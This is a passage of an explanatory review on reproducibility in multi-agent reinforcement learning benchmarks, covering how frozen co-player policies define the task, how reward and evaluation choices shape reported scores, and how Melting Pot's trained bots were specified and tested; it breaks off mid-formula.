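# Reproducibility in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks: Pre-Trained Policies, Documentation and Environment Reuse

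## What a multi-agent benchmark contains and where pre-trained policies enter

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers compare MARL algorithms on benchmarks, which are simulated games or tasks with fixed rules and agreed scoring. Many benchmarks also include policies that were trained earlier and then frozen. These pre-trained policies act as opponents or partners, produce data for other learners, or set the score that a new method has to beat. Anyone who wants to rerun or change such a benchmark needs to know how its policies were trained, but often nobody has documented this.

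### Three predators and one prey

The predator-prey game illustrates most of the vocabulary. Three predators chase one faster prey around two obstacles, under rules currently given in the Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag* documentation. Each animal is an agent, which means it receives information about the state of the game and chooses actions to influence it. The environment is the simulator around the agents, including its positions, speeds, collision rules and rewards. At every time step, each agent receives an observation (a short list of numbers, such as its own velocity and the relative positions of the others) and picks one of five actions, moving in one of four directions or doing nothing. The predators gain 10 points for each collision and the prey loses 10. The prey also loses points for fleeing beyond the edge of the area. The episode ends after 25 steps. The return is the total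 reward from one episode, so six collisions give the predators a return of 60.

A policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. Here it is usually a neural network, which starts out acting more or less at random and improves as the learning algorithm adjusts its weights over many episodes. A checkpoint is the file that stores these weights. Parts of training are random, including the initial weights, the starting positions and the exploratory moves, and all of them are determined by a number called the training seed. Runs of the same algorithm with different seeds can produce quite different policies, so careful researchers train several times and report the spread of results.

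A scenario is one test within an environment, such as three predators chasing one prey among two obstacles for 25 steps. If the prey no longer learns and simply runs on a frozen network, that network is as much a part of the scenario as the obstacles are. The common use of the word "task" somewhat obscures this. The standard textbook, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), and a widely used guide to the simulators, *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* (Agents Lab), both use "task" to mean a setting of the environment's parameters, such as the world size or the number of agents. Two papers can match on every one of those parameters and still use prey with different policies.

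### Why a score depends on who else is playing

The return of a single simulated robot learning to walk depends on its policy, the simulator and chance. In a predator-prey task, the predators' return also depends on the prey. The same three predator networks, with unchanged weights, might collect 60 points against a prey that moves at random and almost nothing against one that has learned to dodge. Both scores would be correct but not comparable. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) go further in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, arguing that a policy that works well against one fixed set of co-players could become useless once those co-players change.

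When two agents learn by playing against each other, their scores may not show whether either is improving. Albrecht and colleagues plot the returns of two such agents in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The curves show no sign of learning, although each agent could by then beat an untrained opponent. Albrecht and colleagues suggest testing the learners at every evaluation against a static opponent, either pre-trained or written by hand. Another option is a pool of saved earlier opponents, but algorithms are easy to compare this way only if they all face the same pool. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same frozen opponents.

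According to *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), one reason to study purely cooperative tasks is that researchers don't have to choose which opponents to evaluate against. The paper's own benchmark avoids this choice only in part, because its cooperating team still fights an enemy army.

### The benchmarks and algorithms that recur

Six benchmarks account for most of the evidence on reproducibility discussed later.

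- The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of 14 small battles from the video game StarCraft II, with one learning agent per unit. According to Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues (2024), in *POGEMA*, it is the most common MARL environment in papers at top conferences.
- The Multi-agent Particle Environment (MPE) is a family of simple two-dimensional games, predator-prey among them, in which agents move, collide and sometimes send messages.
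- Google Research Football is a physics-based football simulator. Its scenarios run from short drills with a few players to full matches of eleven against eleven.
- Overcooked puts cooks in a cramped kitchen, where they have to share out the work and deliver soups quickly. Its makers built it to study coordination between humans and AI.
- Melting Pot tests whether trained agents cope with strangers. Each scenario combines a "substrate" (the map and its rules) with a background population of pre-trained co-players, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) offers over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios.
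- CAGE Challenge 4 simulates the computer network of an enterprise. A team of defending agents protects it against an automated intruder.

Fixed co-players can be hand-written scripts as well as learned policies. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes SMAC and Football as environments where a learning team plays against bots with fixed policies. The standard bots are scripts, as is the intruder in CAGE Challenge 4. A script is in principle easier to document than a network because a person can read it, but the documentation can still be wrong. The SMAC team believed that StarCraft II's built-in AI commanded the enemy army at the "very difficult" level. SMAC had been in wide use for four years when Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, doubted this because the enemy behaved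 so simply. They held the random seed constant, let agents act at random in three scenarios, and switched the AI through its difficulty levels. The rewards agreed to at least the tenth decimal place, and removing the AI from the game changed nothing either. The enemy units were apparently following a single order, from a script in each map file, to march to a given point and attack whatever they met on the way.

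Two algorithms and one family of algorithms come up again and again:

- QMIX learns how valuable each action is for each agent and mixes these values into one value for the team. The mixing is monotonic, meaning that a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's, so each agent can simply choose its own best action. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out the method and applies it to SMAC.
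- MAPPO is a multi-agent version of PPO, a standard single-agent algorithm. It trains a policy network for acting together with a second network, the critic, which judges how well things are going and may use information from all agents during training.
- Independent learners each run a single-agent algorithm and treat everyone else as part of the environment.

*SMACv2* (2022) counted MAPPO and QMIX among the state-of-the-art methods on SMAC. Independent learning is cruder but can do well. In *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), independent PPO agents with shared weights beat the game's built-in bot at difficulty 1.0. Their play was "highly exploitable", however, so beating the bot is poor evidence of how the team would do against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses.

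### Three roles for a pre-trained policy

Pre-trained policies are most visible as co-players. Melting Pot's background populations are the clearest case, and other projects release policies for the same use. *HARL-A* (2025), a framework for training teams of simulated robots against each other, hosts its policies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and a user can load them with one configuration flag and train against them. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) came with football policies that differ in style, including some that specialise in passing and one that has learned to distract the opposing goalkeeper and score easily. A team that trains against the goalkeeper trick will probably learn different habits from one that trains against the passers. The same policies can also provide starting weights for a new policy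 or demonstrations for it to imitate.

A policy can serve as a data generator, playing many episodes while the researcher records them. Other algorithms then learn from the recordings without using the simulator. This is offline MARL, and it suits domains where live trial and error would be too costly or dangerous. Although the policy does not appear in the final experiment, it determines what data the learner has. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that many existing datasets come from hand-designed or static policies and may under-represent critical situations.

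These data-generating policies are poorly documented. In *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Formanek, Beyers and colleagues (2024) surveyed empirical work from leading venues and found that most papers had generated their own datasets, using a variety of algorithms and no consistent names for quality levels. Some did not report the mean return. The same label can also refer to different returns in different papers. For the 2021 method MAICQ, "medium" data had a mean return between 10 and 15, and "good" data between 15 and 20. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) uses SMAC datasets recorded from QMIX policies trained to a "medium" or an "expert" level. Its medium dataset for five marines averages 17.35, which is within MAICQ's "good" range and almost the same as the 17.34 average of its expert dataset for the harder battle of five marines against six. A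 label like "medium" therefore has little meaning outside its own paper unless the paper also provides the returns, and preferably the policy that produced them.

The remaining role for a pre-trained policy is as a published baseline whose score newcomers try to beat. CAGE Challenge 4 has two such defenders with public code and checkpoints, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Later papers compare their own defenders with one or both of them, or test their own attackers against them.

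### What a newcomer needs in order to reuse one

To reuse a policy, a newcomer may need its checkpoint, the format of its observations and actions, its training recipe, and the versions of the surrounding software. Which of these they need depends on the policy's role, and they need more of them if they want to change the scenario.

| Role | To use it as published | To carry it over to a changed scenario |
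|---|---|---|
| Co-player | Checkpoint, observation and action format, software versions | Training recipe, so as to train new co-players |
| Data generator | The recorded dataset, its format and its returns | Checkpoint, if it still fits, or training recipe, so as to record new data |
| Baseline | Checkpoint, evaluation settings, software versions | Training recipe, run with several seeds |

In predator-prey, a checkpoint depends on the exact format of its observations and actions. A predator observes 16 numbers: two for its velocity, two for its position, four for the two obstacles, six for the other three agents, and two for the prey's velocity. The prey observes only 14, because it does not observe other agents' velocities. A predator checkpoint needs 16 inputs, so it cannot run as prey. Adding a third obstacle would raise the predator's count to 18, and existing predator checkpoints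 would no longer run. A mismatch in what the numbers mean is worse than a mismatch in how many there are, because it causes no error. If a new release swapped the codes for "left" and "right", an old checkpoint would still load but would steer the wrong way.

Benchmark software changes over time. According to Farama Foundation's *MPE* documentation, the maintained version of MPE differs from OpenAI's original in that actions are now discrete by default instead of continuous, rewards are consistent, and some observations have been tidied. The page for Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag* in PettingZoo, the library that used to house the game, now carries a warning that the game has moved to a separate package and will be removed from PettingZoo. StarCraft II is a commercial product that still receives updates, and Albrecht and colleagues note that this makes SMAC results hard to reproduce across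 versions.

A release can look complete and still need work before it runs, as the CAGE baselines show. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, had to build a separate software container for each of the two defenders because their dependencies conflict. They also had to pin the version of pyarrow, a library that neither repository declared, because the training framework would not import without it. The released KEEP checkpoint then scored −191.34 on average, close to the published −193.68 (scores are negative because the reward mostly counts damage). After repairing faults in KEEP's training code, they retrained the defender from scratch with three seeds and got averages between −316.72 and −189.97. Three runs are few, but they are enough to show that retraining may not reproduce a published score even when the released checkpoint does.

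### Reproduction, replication and reuse

Rerunning a checkpoint and retraining with KEEP both count as reproduction, which means getting a published result again from the released code, checkpoints and settings. Rerunning tests the reported score of one finished policy, while retraining tests whether the procedure reliably produces policies that good.

Replication from a description means rebuilding something without the original materials, as Michalski and colleagues did with SMAClite. They could not see StarCraft II's source code, so they rebuilt the SMAC battles from their knowledge of the game, a fan-written wiki, and trial and error. The algorithms ranked largely the same as in SMAC, but some scores differed. In the MMM2 battle, three algorithms approached a return of 25 in SMAClite, while the best in SMAC barely reach 17.5. Michalski and colleagues suspect the difference comes from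 a quirk in SMAC's code, which deducts reward whenever an enemy unit heals. They left this out of SMAClite because the SMAC paper's wording gave them no reason to think it was intended.

They also moved agents trained in SMAClite into the original game. Returns were higher than for barely trained agents in all six scenarios, but the MMM2 team's return fell from 24.63 to 6.70. The textbook, which shares two authors with SMAClite, describes this sort of loss as "some degradation in performance", which seems to understate the MMM2 result. The evidence gives decent support for using SMAClite to rank algorithms, but much weaker support for reusing its checkpoints in the original game.

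A newcomer who reuses a benchmark modifies an existing environment or scenario for a new study and has no earlier result to match. Modifying SMAC scenarios means learning StarCraft II's map editor, whereas SMAClite defines units and battles in plain text files that anyone can edit. Editing the scenario is enough when the enemy follows one scripted order. If the enemy is a trained network, someone may also have to retrain it for the new map, which requires knowing how it was trained.

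## Why a fixed co-player changes the task and the measured gain

A frozen network is part of the scenario in an exact sense, and a short calculation shows why. A simulator runs on a transition rule, P(s′ | s, a, b). This is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the focal agents (the ones under evaluation) take actions a and their co-players take actions b. Suppose the co-players follow a fixed policy β, so that in state s they choose b with probability β(b | s). The focal agents control only a. The probability they face is an average over everything the co-players might do, weighted by how often they do it:

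P_β(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b β(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

The expected reward is averaged in the same way. The co-players' actions no longer appear on the left-hand side, but their policy remains as the subscript β. For example, suppose a predator lunges left and catches the prey only if the prey also goes left. With the same simulator code, the lunge succeeds with probability 0.5 if the prey goes left half the time, but only 0.1 if the prey has learned to go left one time in ten.

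Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves that a single agent among fixed others faces an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard single-agent model in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's own action. The best policy in that process is the best response to those particular co-players. With several focal agents, the result is a smaller game, and Leibo and colleagues define a Melting Pot test scenario this way, by averaging over the background players' actions. *Efficient Planning in Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2023) gives a minimal example of how the best response can depend on the co-player's policy. Two agents move together through a few states, and the first agent's best action changes when the second switches from one constant action to the other.

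Two papers that use the same environment code but different checkpoints therefore study different tasks, unless the checkpoints behave identically in every state the focal agents can reach, which nobody can check without both files.

Many co-players also have a memory, usually a recurrent network that carries information between time steps. The formula still works if the state includes the memory m, so β(b | s) becomes β(b | s, m) and the rule must also track how m changes. A goalkeeper that remembers the last three shots is in a different state after three shots to the left than after three to the right, even if every player stands in the same place. The focal agents normally can't see m, which makes their problem partially observable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) treats the other players' policies as the hidden part of the state, which suits an agent that has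 to work out whom it is playing with.

All of this depends on the co-players staying fixed. If they learn at the same time as the focal agents, P_β changes from one episode to the next, and so does the task the focal agents are trying to learn. Freezing the co-players keeps the benchmark task stable, but the score then depends on the particular β chosen.

That score can also overstate how good the focal agents are. Garrido-Merchán analyzes a two-state game in which one player can guarantee a long-run value of 4.74 against the best possible opponent. Against one fixed opponent, an unremarkable policy gets 6.71. The extra 1.97 comes from the opponent's mistakes, and a different checkpoint would make different mistakes.

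### A stag hunt against two bots

In the stag hunt, a small two-player game, the co-player's behavior determines which strategy looks better. Two hunters choose at the same moment whether to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each earns 4. A hunter who hunts stag alone earns 0, and one who hunts hare earns 3 whatever the other does. Against a bot that hunts stag with probability p, "always stag" therefore earns 4p on average and "always hare" earns 3.

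| The bot hunts stag | "Always stag" earns | "Always hare" earns |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 3.6 | 3 |
| 50% of the time | 2 | 3 |

A paper that used the first bot would report that "always stag" scores 20% higher than "always hare", while a paper that used the second would report that it scores a third lower. Both results would be correct, and running more episodes or seeds would not reconcile them. The ranking flips at p = 0.75, the kind of threshold that *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) calls the critical value p*.

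If the bot is a trained network, its p depends on how the training went. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) studies a version that also pays 4 for a shared stag and 3 for a hare caught alone, but pays only 1 each if both hunt hare and can penalize a lone stag hunter heavily. When the penalty is severe, policy-gradient learners (which repeatedly adjust a policy towards actions that earned more) rarely end up hunting stag, so someone who wants a stag-hunting bot may have to restart training many times. The description "we trained the partner with PPO" would fit both the many hare hunters and the rare stag hunter.

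The same thing happens with learned agents that must walk around and gather resources before they meet. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, built a stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid from Melting Pot's components. Agents with little risk aversion learned to hunt stag and earned a team return of about 60 with their own partners, while strongly risk-averse agents learned to hunt hare and earned about 20. The researchers then made one partner deviate from its policy with some probability. As the deviations became more frequent, the stag hunters lost much of their return, while the hare hunters lost little.

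Gonzales and colleagues plot the share of return that each team keeps, which may make the hare hunters look better than they are. A stag team that kept 40% of its 60 points would have 24, more than a hare team that kept all 20 of its points. Which team is better depends on how unreliable its partners are, and so again on β.

### Gains that belong to the pair

In cooperative games, replacing the co-player can sharply lower the score even if the new one is no worse. Garrido-Merchán describes two agents that each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. One training run may settle on "always 0" and another on "always 1". Agents trained together get a perfect score, but an agent from the first run paired with one from the second scores 0.

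*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) reports a milder form of this in SMAC and the particle environment. With five common algorithms, including QMIX and MAPPO, teams whose members had trained together generally scored higher than teams assembled from different seeds of the same algorithm. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses this effect deliberately. It trains ten independent policies that differ only in their random initialisation and saves each at five points in training, which gives 50 candidate partners with varied behaviour and skill. Identifying a co-player therefore requires the checkpoint, because policies can share an algorithm, task and hyperparameters and still behave differently.

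The choice of checkpoint also matters because usually no single policy suits every partner. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020) trained agents in two small cooperative games, some with a single type of scripted teammate and others with all types together. None of the policies did best with every type.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, measure how much of a gain belongs to the focal agent. They save a focal agent F and its partner P before and after training and score all four combinations. Write J₀₀ for the score of the two untrained agents, J₁₀ for the trained focal agent with the untrained partner, J₀₁ for the reverse, and J₁₁ for the two trained agents. The team's gain then splits exactly into three parts:

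J₁₁ − J₀₀ = (J₁₀ − J₀₀) + (J₀₁ − J₀₀) + (J₁₁ − J₁₀ − J₀₁ + J₀₀)

The team's gain combines the focal agent's own gain, the partner's own gain, and any effect that appears only when the two trained agents are paired. In a short navigation experiment, agents trained with Disco103 (a learning rule that was itself found by machine) improved as a team by 1.066. The focal agent's own gain, measured with an untrained partner, was −0.119, so the other two parts added up to 1.185. The negative number alone proves little, because the focal agent had got used to a competent partner. But Luo and Li also paired it with ten partners it had never met, and there its gain was −0.036, with an interval that includes zero, so it had apparently learned little that transferred to other partners. With eight times as much training, its gain with unfamiliar partners rose to 1.38.

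In their wind-flocking task, one agent shelters another from the wind. MAPPO and Disco103 had nearly equal gains with their own partners, at 1.464 and 1.448. With unfamiliar partners, MAPPO gained 0.254 and Disco103 gained 0.799, about three times as much. A benchmark table that listed only team returns would show the two methods as roughly equal and omit this difference.

The largest drop was in Overcooked. MAPPO's cooks scored 18.49 with their training partners but 2.99 with the ten new ones, 9.81 points less than they had scored with those new partners before training. The trained cooks and their new partners also blocked each other 28% of the time, compared with about 10% before training. An untrained cook is of little use, but it seems to get in a competent partner's way less often than a trained cook that follows a routine unfamiliar to its partner.

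### What breaks when someone edits the scenario

Researchers who reuse a benchmark often change its map, observations, reward or team size but keep the trained co-players. This can go wrong in three ways, and only the first produces an error message.

The checkpoint may no longer load, as happens with the predators when someone adds a third obstacle. Changing the team size can have the same effect. *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) describes a grid-based method that gives each agent its own layer of the observation, so adding one agent forces complete retraining. Agents that share one network often receive an identity tag, a row of N numbers for N agents with a 1 in the agent's own position, which helps them take on different roles. According to *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement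 Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026), this tag ties the policy to the team size used in training.

Fixed input sizes are a design choice. *UPDeT* (2021) introduced a transformer-based policy that accepts tasks with different observation and action formats, and its agents transferred between SMAC battles of different sizes. A benchmark whose co-players had such an architecture would still work after more edits, but most existing co-players have whatever architecture their makers chose.

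A checkpoint that loads may still receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. If someone doubles the size of a map without changing the number of obstacles, the observation has the same length but contains distances that weren't in the training data. Preprocessing can make this worse. In *SafeDiSTL* (2026), agents that push a package past obstacles standardise each input with a mean and standard deviation saved from training, then clip the result to between −10 and 10. If the saved standard deviation for some distance were 0.2 metres, every value more than 2 metres above the mean would become 10, and on the larger map that might cover most of the floor. These saved statistics are also easy to leave out of a release because they aren't weights. Without them, the network receives inputs on the wrong scale and plays badly for reasons unrelated to its training.

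The co-player may also still pursue the old reward, because the reward function shapes a policy's weights only during training. Suppose a new study uses the earlier stag hunt to test whether hunters cooperate more when hares are worth less. It cuts the hare's value from 3 to 1 but keeps a bot trained under the old payoffs, which hunts stag only 10% of the time. The focal agent earns 0.4 from stag and 1 from hare, so it learns to hunt hare. The study would conclude that lowering the hare's value doesn't encourage cooperation, although only the focal agent was trained under the new payoffs. A retrained bot might well have switched to stag, which is now the better choice against any partner that hunts stag more than a quarter of the time.

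Keeping the old co-player can be right if the aim is to hold the opponent constant, but the paper has to report this. Changing the reward can reorder algorithms even without frozen co-players. In *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), the gap between methods that pool information during training and independent learners changed sign depending on the reward configuration in the same environment. Changing the reward while keeping the old co-players mixes this effect with the effect of their outdated behavior, and the two can't be separated using the final scores.

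### More seeds do not make up for a single bot

Suppose now that the scenario is intact and two algorithms differ by a few points. Each algorithm trains S times with different seeds, and every resulting team plays the same B co-players. Average each algorithm's scores and subtract. The variance of the measured difference is roughly

σ²_bot / B + 2σ²_seed / S

σ_seed is the standard deviation of a score across training runs, and the 2 accounts for this variation in both algorithms. σ_bot measures how much the gap between the two algorithms varies from one co-player to another. A bot that is equally hard for both algorithms lowers both scores by the same amount and leaves the gap unchanged. The gap changes when a bot favours one side, as in the stag hunt, where the gap between the two strategies was +0.6 with one bot and −1 with the other.

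The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one. With illustrative values of σ_bot = 6 and σ_seed = 5:

| Co-players (B) | Seeds per algorithm (S) | Co-player term | Seed term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 36 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 50 | 36 | 1 | 6.1 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 3.7 |

Ten times as much training cuts the error by only a tenth, because it doesn't reduce the larger term. Adding eight co-players cuts the error by almost half and takes less training. The second design needs 100 training runs for the two algorithms, while the third needs ten, plus at most nine more if somebody has to train every bot from scratch.

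A study with one bot can't measure the spread between bots, so its error bar would reflect only the seeds. Adding seeds would make the result look far more certain but hardly improve it. Going from five seeds to fifty would shrink that error bar from 3.2 to 1.0, but an error bar that included the spread between bots would shrink only from 6.8 to 6.1.

Psychologists have the same difficulty when many participants respond to a few stimuli, such as words or pictures. Participants correspond to seeds here, and stimuli to bots. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* finds that adding participants typically raises the chance of detecting a real effect only up to a ceiling, which is set by the sample of stimuli and may be quite low. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), if an analysis ignores variation between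 stimuli, its false positive rate rises as participants are added, up to 100%.

The co-player term matters only if the claim extends beyond the named bot. "Our team beats this goalkeeper" needs only the seed term, and five seeds give a standard error of 3.2. "Our team is better at scoring" is a claim about goalkeepers in general, so it needs both terms. Papers tend to test whether a team beats one particular goalkeeper but word their conclusions as if they covered goalkeepers in general.

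Luo and Li are unusually explicit that their independent units are training seeds, with twelve blocks of them in the main comparisons. They treat the ten partners as repeated measurements that don't increase the sample size, which is sound practice. It also means that their interval for Disco103's advantage over MAPPO with new partners in Overcooked, 3.49 to 9.46 points, reflects variation in training with those ten partners but leaves out variation from the choice of partners.

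The formula assumes that seeds and bots don't interact, so a lucky training run is equally lucky against every co-player. It also assumes that noise from individual episodes is negligible, which is reasonable if each pairing plays hundreds of them. Finally, it assumes that the bots are independent draws from the population the claim is about. Fifty partners made by saving five checkpoints from each of ten training runs are closer to ten draws than to fifty, and results against nine bots trained with the same recipe provide little evidence about results against scripted opponents or people.

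The seed term can shrink if both algorithms use the same seeds and their scores rise and fall together. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds that this design helps when the correlation is positive and does no harm when it is zero. A correlation of 0.5 would halve the seed term, from 10 to 5 in the first row of the table. The standard error would fall only from 6.8 to 6.4, again because there is just one bot.

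### The interquartile mean and the bootstrap

Researchers usually summarize results on a single task with the mean over seeds and its standard error, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number. Benchmarks with many tasks need a more robust summary, and the standard reference is *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). In it, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues studied single-agent games, mainly Atari, and recommended two tools that multi-agent researchers have since adopted.

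The interquartile mean pools the scores from all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. The scores must first be on a common scale; for Atari, 0 is usually a random player's score and 1 an average human's. For example, the eight scores 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 8.2 have a mean of 1.5, which only one run exceeded. Their interquartile mean, the average of the middle four, is 0.625. The median, 0.6, is similar here, but it varies more from sample to sample because it depends on only one or two values in the middle. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues found that estimating the median precisely took roughly 50 to 100 runs, far more than the three to ten that were common.

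The stratified bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the interquartile mean. With N runs on each of M tasks, each resample draws N runs at random from every task, allowing repeats, and the interquartile mean is recalculated. After thousands of resamples, the range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. "Stratified" means that the runs are drawn separately for each task, so no task is left out by chance.

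The bootstrap still needs enough runs to be reliable. Agarwal and colleagues checked it against a pool of 200 runs of one algorithm and found that it gave good intervals with about ten runs per task, but intervals that were too narrow with three. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap by default, but notes that it generally needs more data than older methods to give a tight interval.

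Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, argue that the interquartile mean and the bootstrap suit cooperative multi-agent work without changes, because a team with a shared reward has a single return to track. The calculations do carry over, but fixed co-players call for more care. The interquartile mean discards the worst quarter of scores, so if a team fails completely with two of ten partners and each partner contributes equally many scores, the summary omits all those failures. The standard bootstrap resamples training runs but not co-players, so its interval covers only variation between training seeds. Covering variation between co-players would require resampling them too, which would have no effect with a single bot because every draw would be the same.

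## Melting Pot: what it takes to adapt a scenario with trained bots

Melting Pot is designed to test agents with unfamiliar co-players, so pre-trained policies are central to the benchmark. It is also a favourable case for reuse, because Google DeepMind released the trained networks along with the code, published two long papers on the scenarios, wrote a guide to adding new ones and answered users' questions. Any gaps a newcomer still finds in this information are therefore probably not due to carelessness.

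### Substrates, bots and scenarios

A Melting Pot scenario fills some of the player slots in a substrate (the game without its players) with a background population of trained networks, called "bots". Researchers may train their focal agents on the substrate by any method and for as long as they like, but never alongside the bots. The focal agents first encounter the bots in the test, with their learning turned off. Leibo and colleagues compare the bots to ImageNet's test images, which researchers must not use to train an image-recognition model.

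In Clean Up, a substrate for seven players, what the focal agents should do depends on the bots. Each apple a player eats is worth 1 point, but apples grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean. Cleaning earns nothing and requires leaving the orchard. In one scenario, three focal agents join four bots that clean almost all the time, so the focal agents should just eat. In another, four focal agents join three bots that only eat, so the focal agents have to do all the cleaning.

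In visitor mode, bots outnumber the focal agents, and the scenario often tests whether a focal agent can adapt to the bots' conventions. Resident mode puts the focal agents in the majority and usually tests whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar bots are present. Some scenarios split the slots evenly between the two groups. The score is the average return of the focal agents only.

Melting Pot draws each focal player independently from the trained population, which penalizes a fixed division of labour. Suppose an algorithm trains seven Clean Up agents, of which one cleans and six eat. If the test draws four of them, with repeats allowed, there is a 54% chance (6/7 to the fourth power) that none cleans. Leibo and colleagues intended this penalty because they want generalists.

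The case for releasing trained bots is strong. When Google DeepMind (2021) announced the suite, there was no systematic benchmark for how well agents generalize to new social situations. One obstacle was that building a single test environment by hand takes about as much work as writing a new computer game. With trained bots, Leibo and colleagues turned 21 substrates into about 85 scenarios. The released checkpoints also give every laboratory the same co-players, which a written training recipe could not do.

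The tests also reveal failures that don't show up in training scores. In Stag Hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky (a game about agreeing on one of two options), Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on their own reward and others on the group's average reward. For two of the algorithms, both kinds of agent did about equally well in training. When tested with the bots, the agents trained on the group's reward scored much closer to random play, because they had only learned to cooperate and defectors could exploit them.

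### What the papers disclose about making the bots

Anyone who wants to change these tests may need to know how the bots were made. Leibo and colleagues describe three steps: specification, training and quality control.

Specification means deciding how a bot should behave and finding a reward that produces that behavior. A substrate emits an event whenever something notable happens, such as one player zapping another, and the designer can attach rewards to these events. Leibo and colleagues list the full scheme for Capture the Flag. A bot earns 1 point for zapping an opponent, 2 for zapping the opponent who carries the flag, 3 for returning its own team's flag, 5 for picking up the enemy's flag and 25 for capturing it, and loses 25 if the other team captures a flag.

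King of the Hill shows why such details matter. Its normal reward is 1 point for every frame in which a player's team controls the hill. Some bots instead earned a point only when they zapped an opponent while their team held the hill. Leibo and colleagues trained both groups with the same algorithm, V-MPO, so naming only the algorithm and the game would not distinguish them. Bots trained with the normal reward mostly stayed near the hill, while the others camped where their opponents enter the game and zapped them as they appeared. Against these camping bots, the focal team has to run for the hill at once.

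For many other bots, the papers give only the behaviour that the reward was meant to produce. The rock specialists in Arena Running with Scissors, a spatial version of rock, paper, scissors, trained with "pseudorewards" of unstated size. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, pairs of players have to guard a room with two entrances and trust each other not to strip it of apples. Leibo and colleagues did not know how to train agents that trust each other, so they penalized bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot then guarded one entrance and picked apples only on its own side. They explain this trick clearly but don't give the size of the penalty. A bot would presumably cross the line anyway if the penalty were too small, and might avoid the room altogether if it were too large. *Melting Pot 2.0* is similarly vague about its boat-race bots, which are "incentivized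 to only paddle".

In the training step, the makers also choose which other bots a bot trains with. Leibo and colleagues wanted bots that could cope with the agents under test, so they trained at least some of them alongside others that were likely to end up behaving like those agents. In Running with Scissors, for example, the rock, paper and scissors specialists trained with "free" bots that received the game's true reward. Training partners can shape a bot as much as its own reward does. The "gullible" bots in Chicken, a game in which two aggressive players hurt each other most, received no special reward. They learned to seek out peaceful players because they had trained among bots that were mostly either purely peaceful or purely aggressive. Anyone recreating the gullible bots would first have to recreate those training partners.

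Leibo and colleagues usually name the algorithm used to train the bots, but the name can be misleading. The 2021 paper reports that most bots were trained with A3C, a standard method. *Melting Pot 2.0* renames this algorithm ACB (Actor-Critic Baseline), partly because it had departed "quite significantly" from the original A3C, so anyone who trained bots with textbook A3C would be using a different method. The 2021 paper also reports that each focal agent trained for a billion steps, but its account of how the bots were made doesn't include how long they trained.

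For quality control, the makers ran each candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots, some familiar and some not, and rejected any that failed to pursue its assigned event. They report neither a pass mark nor the number of rejects. In Allelopathic Harvest, where players plant berries of different colours, *Melting Pot 2.0* uses bots "selected out of a wider set" because they planted more green berries than the others. If the recipe produced such bots in, say, one run out of ten, someone who repeated it once would probably get something else, and could not tell from the paper whether they had made a mistake or been unlucky.

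### Saved models and puppets

Most of the bots in these examples are saved models alone, networks that turn observations directly into actions. Some behaviours, such as cleaning the river only when others do, are hard to produce with a single reward. For these, Melting Pot uses "puppets", which combine a network that can follow several goals with a short hand-written program, the puppeteer, that chooses the current goal.

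The goal g enters the network as a row of zeros with a single 1. The network turns it into a set of learned numbers, e, and feeds these to its memory along with what it has observed. Its output is a mixture of several policies:

π(a | x) = Σ_z α_z(e) π_z(a | x)

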